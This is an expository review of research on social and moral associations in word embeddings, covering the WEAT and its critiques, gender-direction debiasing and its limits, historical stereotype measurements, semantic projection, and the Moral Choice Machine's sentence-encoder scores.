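Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers, changing only the applicants' names, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words and the African American names closer to unpleasant ones, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two different lists of attribute words. This fits the idea that employers reacted to associations common in the language, but it can't show that they did, because the vectors contain no information about the employers.

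Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with facts instead of attitudes, using what they called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. For each of 50 occupations, they took the word's mean cosine similarity with female words, subtracted its mean cosine similarity with male words, and divided by the standard deviation of its similarities with all the gendered words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in official US figures for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

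These correlations make it harder to say what counts as "bias". A vector for *nurse* that is closer to female words than to male ones reflects a stereotype, but it also reflects who works as a nurse. In a blog post after publication, Bryson (2017) suggested that stereotypes might just be real-world regularities that society has decided to change. If so, the regularities alone don't show which of them people want to change.

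### Whether bias is part of meaning

The paper's 2016 draft made a stronger claim than the published version. Its title included the claim that language-derived semantics "necessarily contain human biases", and Narayanan explained the reasoning in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He used "bias" in a morally neutral sense that covered prejudices, facts such as the gender gap in an occupation, and harmless preferences such as a liking for flowers. He wrote that algorithms have no good way of telling these apart. He concluded that "bias is meaning" and that removing it would damage the information the vectors contain about words, so he preferred to control how a system acts on its associations.

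Hal Daumé III, a language processing researcher, objected in the comments. He accepted the results but could find no definition of "meaning" in the draft. As best he could tell, the draft treated "male" as part of the meaning of *doctor*, whereas he saw only a correlation between the two. If the draft defined meaning as whatever patterns of use the vectors pick up, then "bias is meaning" was true by definition and the experiments had not shown it.

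Bryson replied that it might be going too far to say that all bias is meaning, but she defended the underlying view that a word's meaning is how people expect others to use it. On this view, someone who expects to hear *she* after *nurse* has learned something about the word as well as about hospitals.

Daumé's point about circularity seems right, and the published paper's results don't depend on the slogan. They show that the associations are in the text, whatever one calls them. The disagreement matters more for moral words than for occupations. *Murder* means a wrongful killing, so condemnation is part of its meaning on either account. Many people also condemn gambling, but others don't, and a speaker can understand the word without taking a side. Bryson's view implies that the disapproval surrounding *gambling* in text is part of the word's meaning, while Daumé's implies that it is a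 fact about some of the people who write about gambling.

Another commenter, Harald Korneliussen, raised a problem that applies under either view. An angry essay objecting to the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in any vectors learned from it.

### Word lists and word frequency

The WEAT became a standard tool, and *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still calls it arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that its results depend heavily on the choice of words. With one word in each set, the variance within the groups is zero, so the effect size d is always 2 or −2. They used this to get opposite results about two neutral objects.

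| Attribute words | d for *door* against *curtain* | p-value | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine*, *feminine* | 2.0 | 0.0 | *Door* is more male |
| *woman*, *man* | 2.0 | 0.0 | *Door* is more female |

The p-values are zero because two words can be split in only two ways, and neither split can score higher than the better of the two. Sets this small are an extreme case, and the 2017 results used 6 to 32 words per target set. Caliskan and colleagues also took their lists from earlier psychological studies, so they had little opportunity to pick words that favored a particular result. They dropped some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, then removed the same number of European American names at random. Word choice is a more serious problem for later researchers who write their own lists. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for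 the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, studied a different bias score and argued that no list can be considered the correct one. They recommended reporting how the score varies over many sampled lists.

Word frequency causes a subtler distortion. More common words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by vector length. Suppose a neutral word has length 1 and the same dot product, 1.2, with *pleasant* and *unpleasant*. If *pleasant* has length 4 and *unpleasant* has length 3, the cosines are 0.30 and 0.40, and the neutral word appears to lean towards *unpleasant*. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for skip-gram and GloVe, the WEAT gives a neutral word a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. Pairs such as *man* and *woman* roughly meet this condition, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

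The frequency of the names also matters. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets to calculate a WEAT score for each of 214 American metropolitan areas, with the names and attribute words from the 2017 paper. Areas with higher anti-Black scores also tended to have higher average racial bias on the IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. This looked like good evidence that the WEAT measures local prejudice.

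But when van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The same happened with four other measures, including residential segregation. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, so a rare name ends up closer to negative words even if nobody writes anything bad about people who have it. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas with few Black residents, and the WEAT had mostly measured this difference in frequency.

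This is the strongest objection to the 2017 finding on names. At least some of the African American names were rarer in that corpus too, which is why the study left some out. Van Loon and colleagues also cite a later study by Robert Wolfe and Caliskan herself, which found that the bias towards minority groups' names was strongly related to how often the names occurred. Frequency is a less obvious explanation for why mathematics is associated with *man* and the arts with *woman*, since those attribute words are about equally common.

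### Which documents produce the effect

Brunet and colleagues traced the associations back to individual documents. Retraining the vectors after deleting each article would take far too long, so they derived a formula that estimates how the vectors would change. When they tested it by deleting groups of articles and retraining, the estimates matched the real changes almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985.

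In GloVe vectors from twenty years of *New York Times* articles, the effect size for science and the arts was 1.14. Removing the roughly 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed its sign. Accuracy on analogy questions did not noticeably change. Removing random articles almost never made a difference.

The number is small partly because the test counts each target word equally, however rare it is, and a few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way. Many of the influential articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their lists. Someone could exploit this to manipulate a WEAT score.

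When Brunet and colleagues read the 50 most influential articles, they found that most had affected the bias in ways that made sense. Articles that increased it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. Those that reduced it included interviews with female doctors and an article on the "glass ceiling" in astronomy. Some of the 50 contained synonyms of the test's science and arts words but none of the words themselves. The association came from ordinary reporting about who did what, and probably few of the writers meant to express a view about women and science.

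The results also depend on the corpus. Brunet and colleagues tested instruments and weapons, one of the two associations that Greenwald and colleagues had chosen because nearly everyone shares them. The effect was 1.32 in the *New York Times* but only 0.11, and not significant, in Simple English Wikipedia. The Wikipedia corpus was much smaller, and Brunet and colleagues used vectors of only 75 numbers for it. Scores also varied between training runs on the same text.

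A low score is therefore weak evidence that an association is missing. Schröder and colleagues show that d can be zero even when individual words have strong associations, if these cancel out within each set. *The SAME score* (2022) similarly concludes that high effect sizes indicate bias but low ones mean little. This suits the WEAT's original purpose of demonstrating that certain associations exist. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) criticises the later use of WEAT scores to predict how software built on the vectors will behave, finding that they predict it poorly.

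### Doubts about the human test

The comparison with people is only as valid as the IAT, and psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that there is no evidence that it detects hidden attitudes or predicts much beyond what questionnaires do. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) found an average correlation of just 0.079 between IAT scores and 250 outcomes. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* (2022) notes that a person's scores can differ quite a lot between occasions, which makes the test unsuitable for labelling individuals. Greenwald replies that statistically small effects can have large consequences for society.

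Most of this criticism concerns individuals, whereas the 2017 comparison used group averages. The criticism hardly matters for flowers and insects, because the students in 1998 gave the same answer on a questionnaire, with an effect size of 1.61. But it does undermine the idea that the vectors reveal people's *hidden* attitudes. Greenwald, who invented the IAT, makes a related point with Wang and Xue in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019). They argue that the WEAT mixes attitudes people state openly with those they would rather not admit.

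Wang and colleagues compared sentences that name a group with sentences that mention typical members of it. They treat the first kind as explicit bias and the second as implicit. On English Wikipedia, sentences that named the groups were more positive about African Americans, while sentences with personal names were more positive about European Americans. The labelling is open to doubt because a sentence about a person may be negative for reasons unrelated to the person's group. But the reversal shows that the same corpus can give opposite results depending on whether a test uses group names or personal names, and the 2017 test on race used personal names.

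### Associations that nobody chose in advance

Later work suggests that the researchers' choice of words was not the main reason for the 2017 results. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that picked the words itself. It sorted first names into 12 groups and 30,000 common words into 64 categories, using only how close their vectors were. It had no information about race, sex or age, but the name groups largely followed them. One group, which included Janice, Jeanette and Mattie, was 98% female and had an average birth year of 1968.

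Within each category, the program then chose the three words most strongly associated with each group of names. To test whether chance could explain the associations, it repeated the search 10,000 times, each time randomly rotating the name vectors, which kept the distances between names but scrambled their relation to the other words. This left 235 significant associations in word2vec's vectors, 160 in those of a newer method called fastText, and 442 in GloVe's.

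Swinger and colleagues checked the strongest of these with American crowdworkers who had passed a test on recognising the name groups. The workers saw three words, such as *registered nurse*, *homemaker* and *chairwoman*, and chose the group that society would stereotypically link with them. They chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would match the program's choice roughly one time in eight. The workers' most common choice matched it 65% of the time overall. Agreement was 80% for fastText, 72% for word2vec and 48% for GloVe, the method behind the 2017 results.

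This is good evidence that the vectors contain real stereotypes, and word frequency alone probably wouldn't link *homemaker* to the Janice group. But the check covered only the twelve strongest categories in each set of vectors, and workers earned a bonus for agreeing with one another, which rewarded familiar stereotypes. The program also missed groups that first names don't distinguish well, such as Asian Americans, whom it found only when Swinger and colleagues gave it surnames.

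The workers answered questions about society's stereotypes, not their own beliefs. The program found the stereotypes in the vectors but did not identify which ones people objected to. Swinger and colleagues asked workers separately how offensive the matching associations were, and workers rated 35% of those from word2vec as offensive.

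## Gender, class and other human ratings found as directions

The WEAT returns one number for a comparison between lists of words, whereas a direction gives every word in the vocabulary its own score. A year before the WEAT appeared in print, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, set out to find and remove a gender direction in the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles.

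*Male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected. Counting these phrases would therefore wrongly suggest that nursing is a man's job. The vector for *nurse* is still closer to *female*, because training uses all the words that appear around *nurse*.

### Ten pairs and a principal component

Subtracting *he* from *she* gives a first estimate of the gender direction, but no single pair is reliable. *Man* can mean humanity, and *grandfather* is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including *woman* and *man*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. To check the pairs, they asked crowdworkers for 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and 100 that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They then used each pair to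 classify the words, assigning each word the gender of the pair member it was closer to. Accuracy with *she* and *he* was 92% on the first list and 89% on the second. The lowest accuracy was 75%, for *Mary* and *John* on definitions and for *female* and *male* on stereotypes.

They combined the pairs with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variation. The invented example below has three pairs and two numbers per word. The last three columns show how far each difference extends along three candidate directions.

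| Pair | Difference | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) | Along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she − he | (8, 6) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| woman − man | (5, 10) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| daughter − son | (11, 2) | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum of squares | | 210 | 140 | 300 |

The squared lengths of the three differences add up to 350. The horizontal axis captures 210 of this, or 60%, and the vertical axis captures 40%. The direction (0.8, 0.6) captures 86%, more than any other, so it is the first component. The second component, (−0.6, 0.8), captures the remaining 14%, which is there because the three differences are not parallel.

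PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the data. Here, that would remove what the three differences have in common, which is their average, (8, 6). Only the variation among them would remain, and PCA would return (−0.6, 0.8). Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by measuring each word from the midpoint of its own pair. *She* and *he* then lie at equal distances on opposite sides of their midpoint, so the average is already zero.

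In the real vectors, the first component accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. With random vectors, the share of variation explained declines gradually from one component to the next. Researchers later used this method to look for a moral direction.

To test whether word2vec's gender associations matched people's, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from *he* to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the *he* end. Ten crowdworkers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and the ranking from their judgments correlated with word2vec's at 0.51. Word2vec's ranking correlated more closely, at 0.81, with the ranking from GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl.

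### The programmer and the homemaker

The analogy in the title comes from the same vectors, which give *homemaker* as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" The search excluded the input words, as is usual, so it could not return *computer programmer* itself.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from a different search, which looks for whole pairs of words. It gives a pair x and y this score:

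cosine(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1, and otherwise 0

All the vectors have length 1, so the limit on distance requires the two words' vectors to have a cosine of at least 0.5. Without the limit, the best female partner for almost any word would be *her*.

Ten crowdworkers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least five workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*, and 29 as stereotyped, such as *sewing* and *carpentry* or *nurse* and *surgeon*. This search also can't return a neutral pair such as *nurse* and *nurse*, because a word minus itself is zero and has no direction. The 29 pairs therefore show that stereotyped contrasts run parallel to the contrast between *she* and *he*, but not that a stereotype fits the vectors better than a neutral answer would.

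### Removing the direction

If g is the gender direction, with length 1, the removal changes each word vector w to

w − (w · g) g

and then stretches the result back to length 1. The new vector has a dot product of zero with g. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to every word except those that refer to one sex by definition. They started a list of exceptions from 218 words with suitable dictionary definitions, and a program extended it to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in Google's vectors.

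A second step made pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* identical except along g, so that *babysit* would be equally close to both. One drawback is that *grandfather* loses some of its link to regulations.

In the paper's own tests, the method reduced the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 from 19% to 6%. It also changed the answer to "He is to doctor as she is to what?" from *nurse* to *physician*. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57%.

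Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that gender can link two words that don't refer to it. *Receptionist* was much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they attributed 67% of its similarity to *softball* to gender. After they removed the gender component, *receptionist* was no longer among the five words nearest the *softball* end of the line between *softball* and *football*. *Infielder* and *major leaguer* had joined the five, and *bookkeeper* remained.

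### What the removal left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of this indirect association remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as *mother*, and used a program to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters based only on closeness. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested whether it could predict the original lean of 4,000 others. For each profession, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

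They ran the same tests on a second method, by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which trains GloVe to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that users can delete.

| Test | Word2vec, before | Word2vec, after removal | Ordinary GloVe | Zhao's GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of a profession's original lean with its male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

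Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. So much remained because removing the gender direction barely changes how similar occupation words are to each other. If *nurse* and *receptionist* each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction and 0.50 with each other, their shared gender component contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to that 0.50. Removing it and stretching the vectors back to unit length leaves a cosine of 0.46 / 0.96, or 0.48, so the words are still neighbours. In the real vectors, the average occupation had a cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction, ignoring sign, so the typical change is smaller still.

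A direction can therefore measure a property well without containing all the information about it. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". The same caution applies to any property that researchers find as a direction. Setting every word's score to zero doesn't remove the property from the vectors, because it can still be inferred from a word's similarity to other words.

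Some of what remained may not be gender. The most female words included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male ones included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. Words about clothes and words about sport would probably form separate clusters even if nobody associated either with a sex, so 92.5% likely overstates how much gender information survived. Even so, a program that sorts résumés, Gonen and Goldberg's example, could learn to favour men from the remaining cues without using *he* or *she*.

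Other results suggest that removing a gender direction reduces these associations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) scored 62 occupations by gender association in GloVe and found a correlation of 0.57 with the proportion of men in each job in British employment figures. After they removed the direction from *herself* to *himself*, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer significant. But the difference between male and female names in their links to work and family shrank by only 37.5% for the names in the 2017 study. Swinger and colleagues found that names in Bolukbasi's debiased vectors still fell into groups by sex, though far fewer words had significant associations with the most male and most female groups.

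### A century of census figures

Removing gender from word vectors is useful for an engineer, but a historian might prefer to keep it as a measurement. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared such measurements with records from outside the text. They used Google's news vectors for the present and nine sets of vectors for the past, each from one decade of American writing between 1910 and 1990.

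They measured distances instead of positions along a line, but the two are closely related. Let a be the average vector for words about women and b the average for words about men. For any word w,

|w − b|² − |w − a|² = 2 w · (a − b) + |b|² − |a|²

The last two terms are the same for every word, so ranking words by this difference is the same as ranking them along the line from b to a. Garg and colleagues used plain distances instead of squared ones, which should give a similar order.

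The table shows how well the scores matched the outside evidence. The paper reports r², the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains. The last column gives the square root of r², which is the size of the correlation.

| Outside evidence | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Women's share of occupations, weakest decade from 1910 to 1990 | 0.123 | 0.35 |
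| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Surveys of gender stereotypes, 1977 and 1990, weaker result | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| Surveys of stereotypes about Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 0.472 | 0.69 |

The results for Asian occupations and for adjectives about men and women are weak. The method identifies ethnic groups by surname, and the Asian list contained only 20 names, most of them Chinese. It couldn't cover Black Americans because they share too many surnames with white Americans. In the historical vectors for every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words about men.

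Garg and colleagues also tested whether the vectors reflect an occupation's actual gender makeup or people's beliefs about it. Crowdworkers' ratings of how male or female an occupation seems explained 66% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 45% for the census figures. The parts of the ratings and the vectors that the census figures couldn't predict correlated at 0.81. Where people think of a job as more female than it is, the vectors tend to be skewed the same way. This is evidence against the view that the vectors' stereotypes only record who does which job, which the 2017 correlations with employment had left open.

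The historical vectors also associate groups with moral language. In 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames included *barbaric*, *monstrous*, *hateful* and *cruel*. By 1990, the list included *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive*. The earlier words are condemnations, and the change shows that condemnation of a group can appear in word vectors and later fade. It doesn't show that the vectors encode which acts deserve to be called cruel.

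### Class, race, size and danger

Census figures exist for only a few properties, so other researchers compared directions with surveys. For *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, vehicles, kinds of music and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. Respondents rated, for example, how feminine or masculine a steak is. Other scales ran from working class to upper class and from white to African American. The researchers made each direction by averaging the differences between six to ten pairs of opposites, such as *richest* and *poorest*, without PCA.

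| Vectors | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| GloVe, web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Word2vec, Google Books, 2000 to 2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The correlations for class ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. The method failed most clearly on race in Google Books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that this corpus has too many technical reports and scientific publications to contain many racial associations. They had also converted the corpus to lower case, which left only four usable pairs of opposites for race.

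Projections also did badly where people saw little difference between the items. Survey respondents saw almost no racial difference between items of clothing, and the news vectors ordered pairs of these items correctly only 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. Respondents saw sharp racial differences between first names, and the vectors ordered every pair of names correctly.

The vectors also reproduced a mistake that survey respondents made. Both placed techno towards the white end of the scale, although music historians credit Black artists in Detroit with helping to create it in the 1980s. Agreement with a survey therefore shows that the vectors match what people believe, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

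These directions account for very little of the variation among words. In the news vectors, gender accounts for 0.57% of it, race for 0.48% and class for 0.47%. The average direction in a 300-dimensional space accounts for 0.33%, so even gender accounts for less than twice the average. The strongest single direction accounts for 3.65%. Researchers can therefore easily recover a property if they know which words to subtract, even when it would be very hard to notice otherwise.

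Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, extended the method to 17 properties, including size, danger, wetness, cost and valence. They pointed out that a single similarity score can't capture how people compare things, since dolphins and alligators, for example, are alike in size but differ in intelligence and danger. To measure size, they took three words for each end, *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and averaged the nine possible differences between the two sets. They then projected animal names onto the resulting line, and did the same for other properties and for eight more categories, including sports, cities and mythological creatures.

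For each combination of a category and a property, 25 people rated the category's items on that property from 0 to 100. Grand and colleagues report that the projections of the GloVe vectors, which were not trained on any ratings, recovered these ratings across a range of categories and properties.

The researchers started with 56 combinations of category and feature, and dropped four because the raters barely agreed with one another, with average correlations below 0.07. These were cities by temperature, cities by wealth, clothing by size and clothing by arousal (how exciting it is). Dropping them was reasonable, since the vectors can't match a consensus that doesn't exist. But this also means the method can succeed only where people largely agree, and people disagree about many moral questions.

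The nine lines for a property were far from parallel. On average, each had a cosine of 0.53 with the average of the other eight, an angle of about 58 degrees. The corresponding cosine for lines from different properties was 0.095, or about 85 degrees. Size is clearly distinct from wetness in these vectors, but it is more like a set of loosely aligned directions than a single direction.

### From good and bad to right and wrong

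None of the 17 properties was moral, although valence comes close. Kozlowski's team later tested scales closer to morality, using a 1950s survey in which 30 students rated 360 common words on 20 scales. They projected 349 of those words onto matching directions in word vectors trained on books from that decade. The projections correlated positively and significantly with the students' ratings on all 20 scales. Six correlations were above 0.60, including those for kind/cruel, good/bad, true/false and beautiful/ugly. As with Osgood's evaluation factor, the result for kind/cruel may reflect general approval more than moral judgment.

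Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found a similar overlap when they scored social groups, such as Christians, Muslims and the unemployed. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes how they placed 20 groups on a line from bad to good, and on separate lines for warmth and competence. In the vectors, groups that scored high on warmth tended to score high on competence too. A well-known psychological theory predicts instead that the two will be unrelated, or that groups high on one will be low on the other, since people may think of a group as kind but incapable.

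Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, separated moral content from general pleasantness more deliberately. Their seed words came from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list that accompanies a psychological theory dividing morality into areas such as care, fairness and loyalty. They applied it to historical vectors covering centuries of text, in three steps:

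1. Moral relevance: whether a concept belongs with moral words or with neutral ones.
2. Moral polarity: whether it belongs with words for right or words for wrong.
3. Moral category: which area of morality it belongs to.

The model has no parameters to fit, so nobody had to label historical concepts as right or wrong to train it. Xie and colleagues used it to trace how moral sentiment towards concepts such as slavery and democracy changed over time, and to study why that sentiment changed faster for some concepts than for others.

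Of these studies, this one comes closest to reading a moral judgment from word vectors, because its scale runs from wrong to right. For a subject like slavery, the first step should be more dependable than polarity, because defenders and opponents both argued in moral terms and word vectors barely distinguish a claim from its denial. The scores are also hard to check. Garg and colleagues could compare theirs with a 1933 survey of students, but there are no opinion polls on slavery from 1850. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) offers a different check by automatically identifying the textual sources of a moral change, which a historian can then read.

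## The Moral Choice Machine, 2019 to 2020

A word embedding gives *kill* the same vector in "kill time" as in "kill people". To score actions instead of words, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt used sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence with one vector. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) compared the vector for a question such as "Should I murder people?" with the vectors for "yes" and "no" answers. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) added phrases and historical texts in a longer article with the same title, and concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of people's moral choices. Their tables support the weaker conclusion that the scores mostly follow how pleasant the words in the question are.

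### From a question to a score

The vectors came from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program Google released in 2018 that turns any English sentence into 512 numbers. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions. The simpler one averages the vectors of a sentence's words and pairs of neighbouring words, then passes the average through a neural network. The other is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, and takes word order into account.

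Both versions learned from Wikipedia, news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. One training task resembled word2vec's but used neighbouring sentences instead of neighbouring words, and another used remarks and replies from conversations. A third used labelled data, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which people had marked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These labels don't concern right and wrong, but training on replies and contradictions may well have helped the encoder tell fitting answers from unfitting ones. The results therefore can't show what a program would learn from unlabelled text alone.

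For a question with the vector q, the score is

score = cosine(q, "Yes, you should") − cosine(q, "No, you should not")

If "Should I murder people?" had a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the "yes" answer and 0.49 with the "no" answer (invented figures), its score would be 0.42 − 0.49 = −0.07. Jentzsch and colleagues put each action into ten questions. Three began with "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I", and the other seven asked whether the action is *okay*, *allowed*, *recommended*, *desired*, *polite*, *good behaviour* or *exemplary*. The action's overall score is the average of the ten scores.

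Schramowski and colleagues used several questions because the right answer can depend on the wording. But averaging across the questions mixes whether an action is permitted with whether it is advisable or polite. Eating bread is allowed but not especially admirable, so it isn't clear what its average should be.

If all the vectors have length 1, the score equals the dot product of q with the difference between the two answer vectors. This places each question on a line from "no" to "yes", much as Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on a line from *he* to *she*. Jentzsch and colleagues first tried the method on gender by comparing "Was the plumber here today?" with "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". The method scored *plumber* and *president* as male and *receptionist* and *nurse* as female, which matched the earlier work on word vectors.

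### Fifty dos and fifty don'ts

To find actions to score, the researchers then took about 20,000 verbs from Google's word2vec vectors. They gave each verb a WEAT score for its association with pleasant versus unpleasant words, using two word lists merged from earlier Implicit Association Tests. The 50 highest-scoring verbs became the "dos" and the 50 lowest became the "don'ts". The table gives some of the ten most extreme verbs on each side, with their 2020 scores.

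| Verb | Group | Moral score | WEAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| smile | do | 0.034 | 0.116 |
| sightsee | do | 0.028 | 0.090 |
| hug | do | 0.023 | 0.115 |
| brunch | do | 0.022 | 0.103 |
| gift | do | 0.018 | 0.130 |
| murder | don't | −0.051 | −0.114 |
| poison | don't | −0.052 | −0.131 |
| rot | don't | −0.055 | −0.099 |
| harm | don't | −0.073 | −0.110 |
| negative | don't | −0.076 | −0.101 |

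Across all 100 verbs, the moral scores correlated with the WEAT scores at 0.73. This was the researchers' main evidence for expecting AI systems to pick up human ideas of right and wrong as they learned language.

The 2020 article has an error in its summary figures. It gives average scores of −0.007 for the dos and −0.369 for the don'ts, but the second average is impossible because no don't scores below −0.076. The 2019 paper lists the same verbs with scores ten times as large, such as 0.348 for *smile* and −0.763 for *negative*, and its abstract describes the score as a sum over the questions. Schramowski and colleagues apparently divided the individual scores by ten, to turn sums into averages, but kept the old group figures. *BERT has a Moral Compass*, a December 2019 preprint that introduced a moral direction based on PCA, gives averages of −0.001 and −0.037 for the same encoder, which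 fits this explanation.

The error doesn't affect the correlation, which stays the same when every score shrinks by the same factor. But the corrected differences are small. The average "do" scores almost exactly zero, so a typical pleasant verb is about as close to "no" as to "yes". The dividing line between the groups lies near −0.02, and only an action's rank is informative, not the sign of its score.

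### What the correlation of 0.73 compares

The 0.73 is the agreement between two measurements made on vectors, one from word2vec and one from the sentence encoder. The word2vec measurements were also used to choose the verbs. Neither paper collected people's ratings of the verbs as right or wrong.

The selection was partly circular as well. Eleven of the 50 dos, including *hug*, *cuddle* and *love*, were on the list of pleasant words, and six of the don'ts, including *murder*, *poison* and *pollute*, were on the unpleasant list. The WEAT averages a verb's cosines with the 46 pleasant words, and a word's cosine with itself is 1, so being on the list added 1/46, or about 0.022, to *hug*'s WEAT score, almost a fifth of its total of 0.115.

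The correlation also depends almost entirely on the contrast between the two groups. Schramowski and colleagues report a t-statistic of 10.20 for the difference between the dos' and the don'ts' moral scores. For two groups of 50, this can be converted into the correlation between the moral score and a simple yes-or-no label for being a do:

r = t / √(t² + 98) = 10.20 / √(104.04 + 98) = 0.72

The list a verb came from therefore predicts its moral score about as well as its exact WEAT score does. The researchers had also selected the 100 most extreme verbs out of 20,000. Selecting extremes raises the correlation, so the correlation across all 20,000 verbs would probably be well below 0.73.

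The result is still somewhat informative because the ten questions don't use the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and word2vec and the sentence encoder learned by different methods. The correlation shows that a verb's pleasantness in word2vec helps predict whether a question containing that verb is closer to "yes" or "no" in the sentence encoder, even though nobody designed the encoder to do that.

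Tests on this encoder already called for caution. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied WEAT-style tests to it and six other models. In the test that links male names with careers and female names with family, the encoder's effect size was 0.02 for the bare words and 0.83 for the same words in short sentences, such as "This is Katie," that were meant to add nothing. May and colleagues suggested that these sentences may not be neutral, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for whole sentences. They also warned that results might not hold for words outside the test, a weakness the Darmstadt questions share.

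### Killing time and killing people

Schramowski and colleagues then scored phrases, which was their reason for using sentences. Some of the rankings make sensible distinctions between phrases with the same verb, which a single score for the verb couldn't have produced. "Kill time" scored above "kill mosquitos", which scored above "kill people". "Help old people" scored above "help a thief", and "greet my friend" scored above "greet my enemy". Having a gun to hunt animals scored higher than having one to kill people.

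Comparisons between different actions went much worse, as the scores in this table show.

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 |
| Kill time | 0.009 |
| Smile to a murderer | 0.006 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.039 |
| Eat bread | −0.041 |
| Be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 |
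| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

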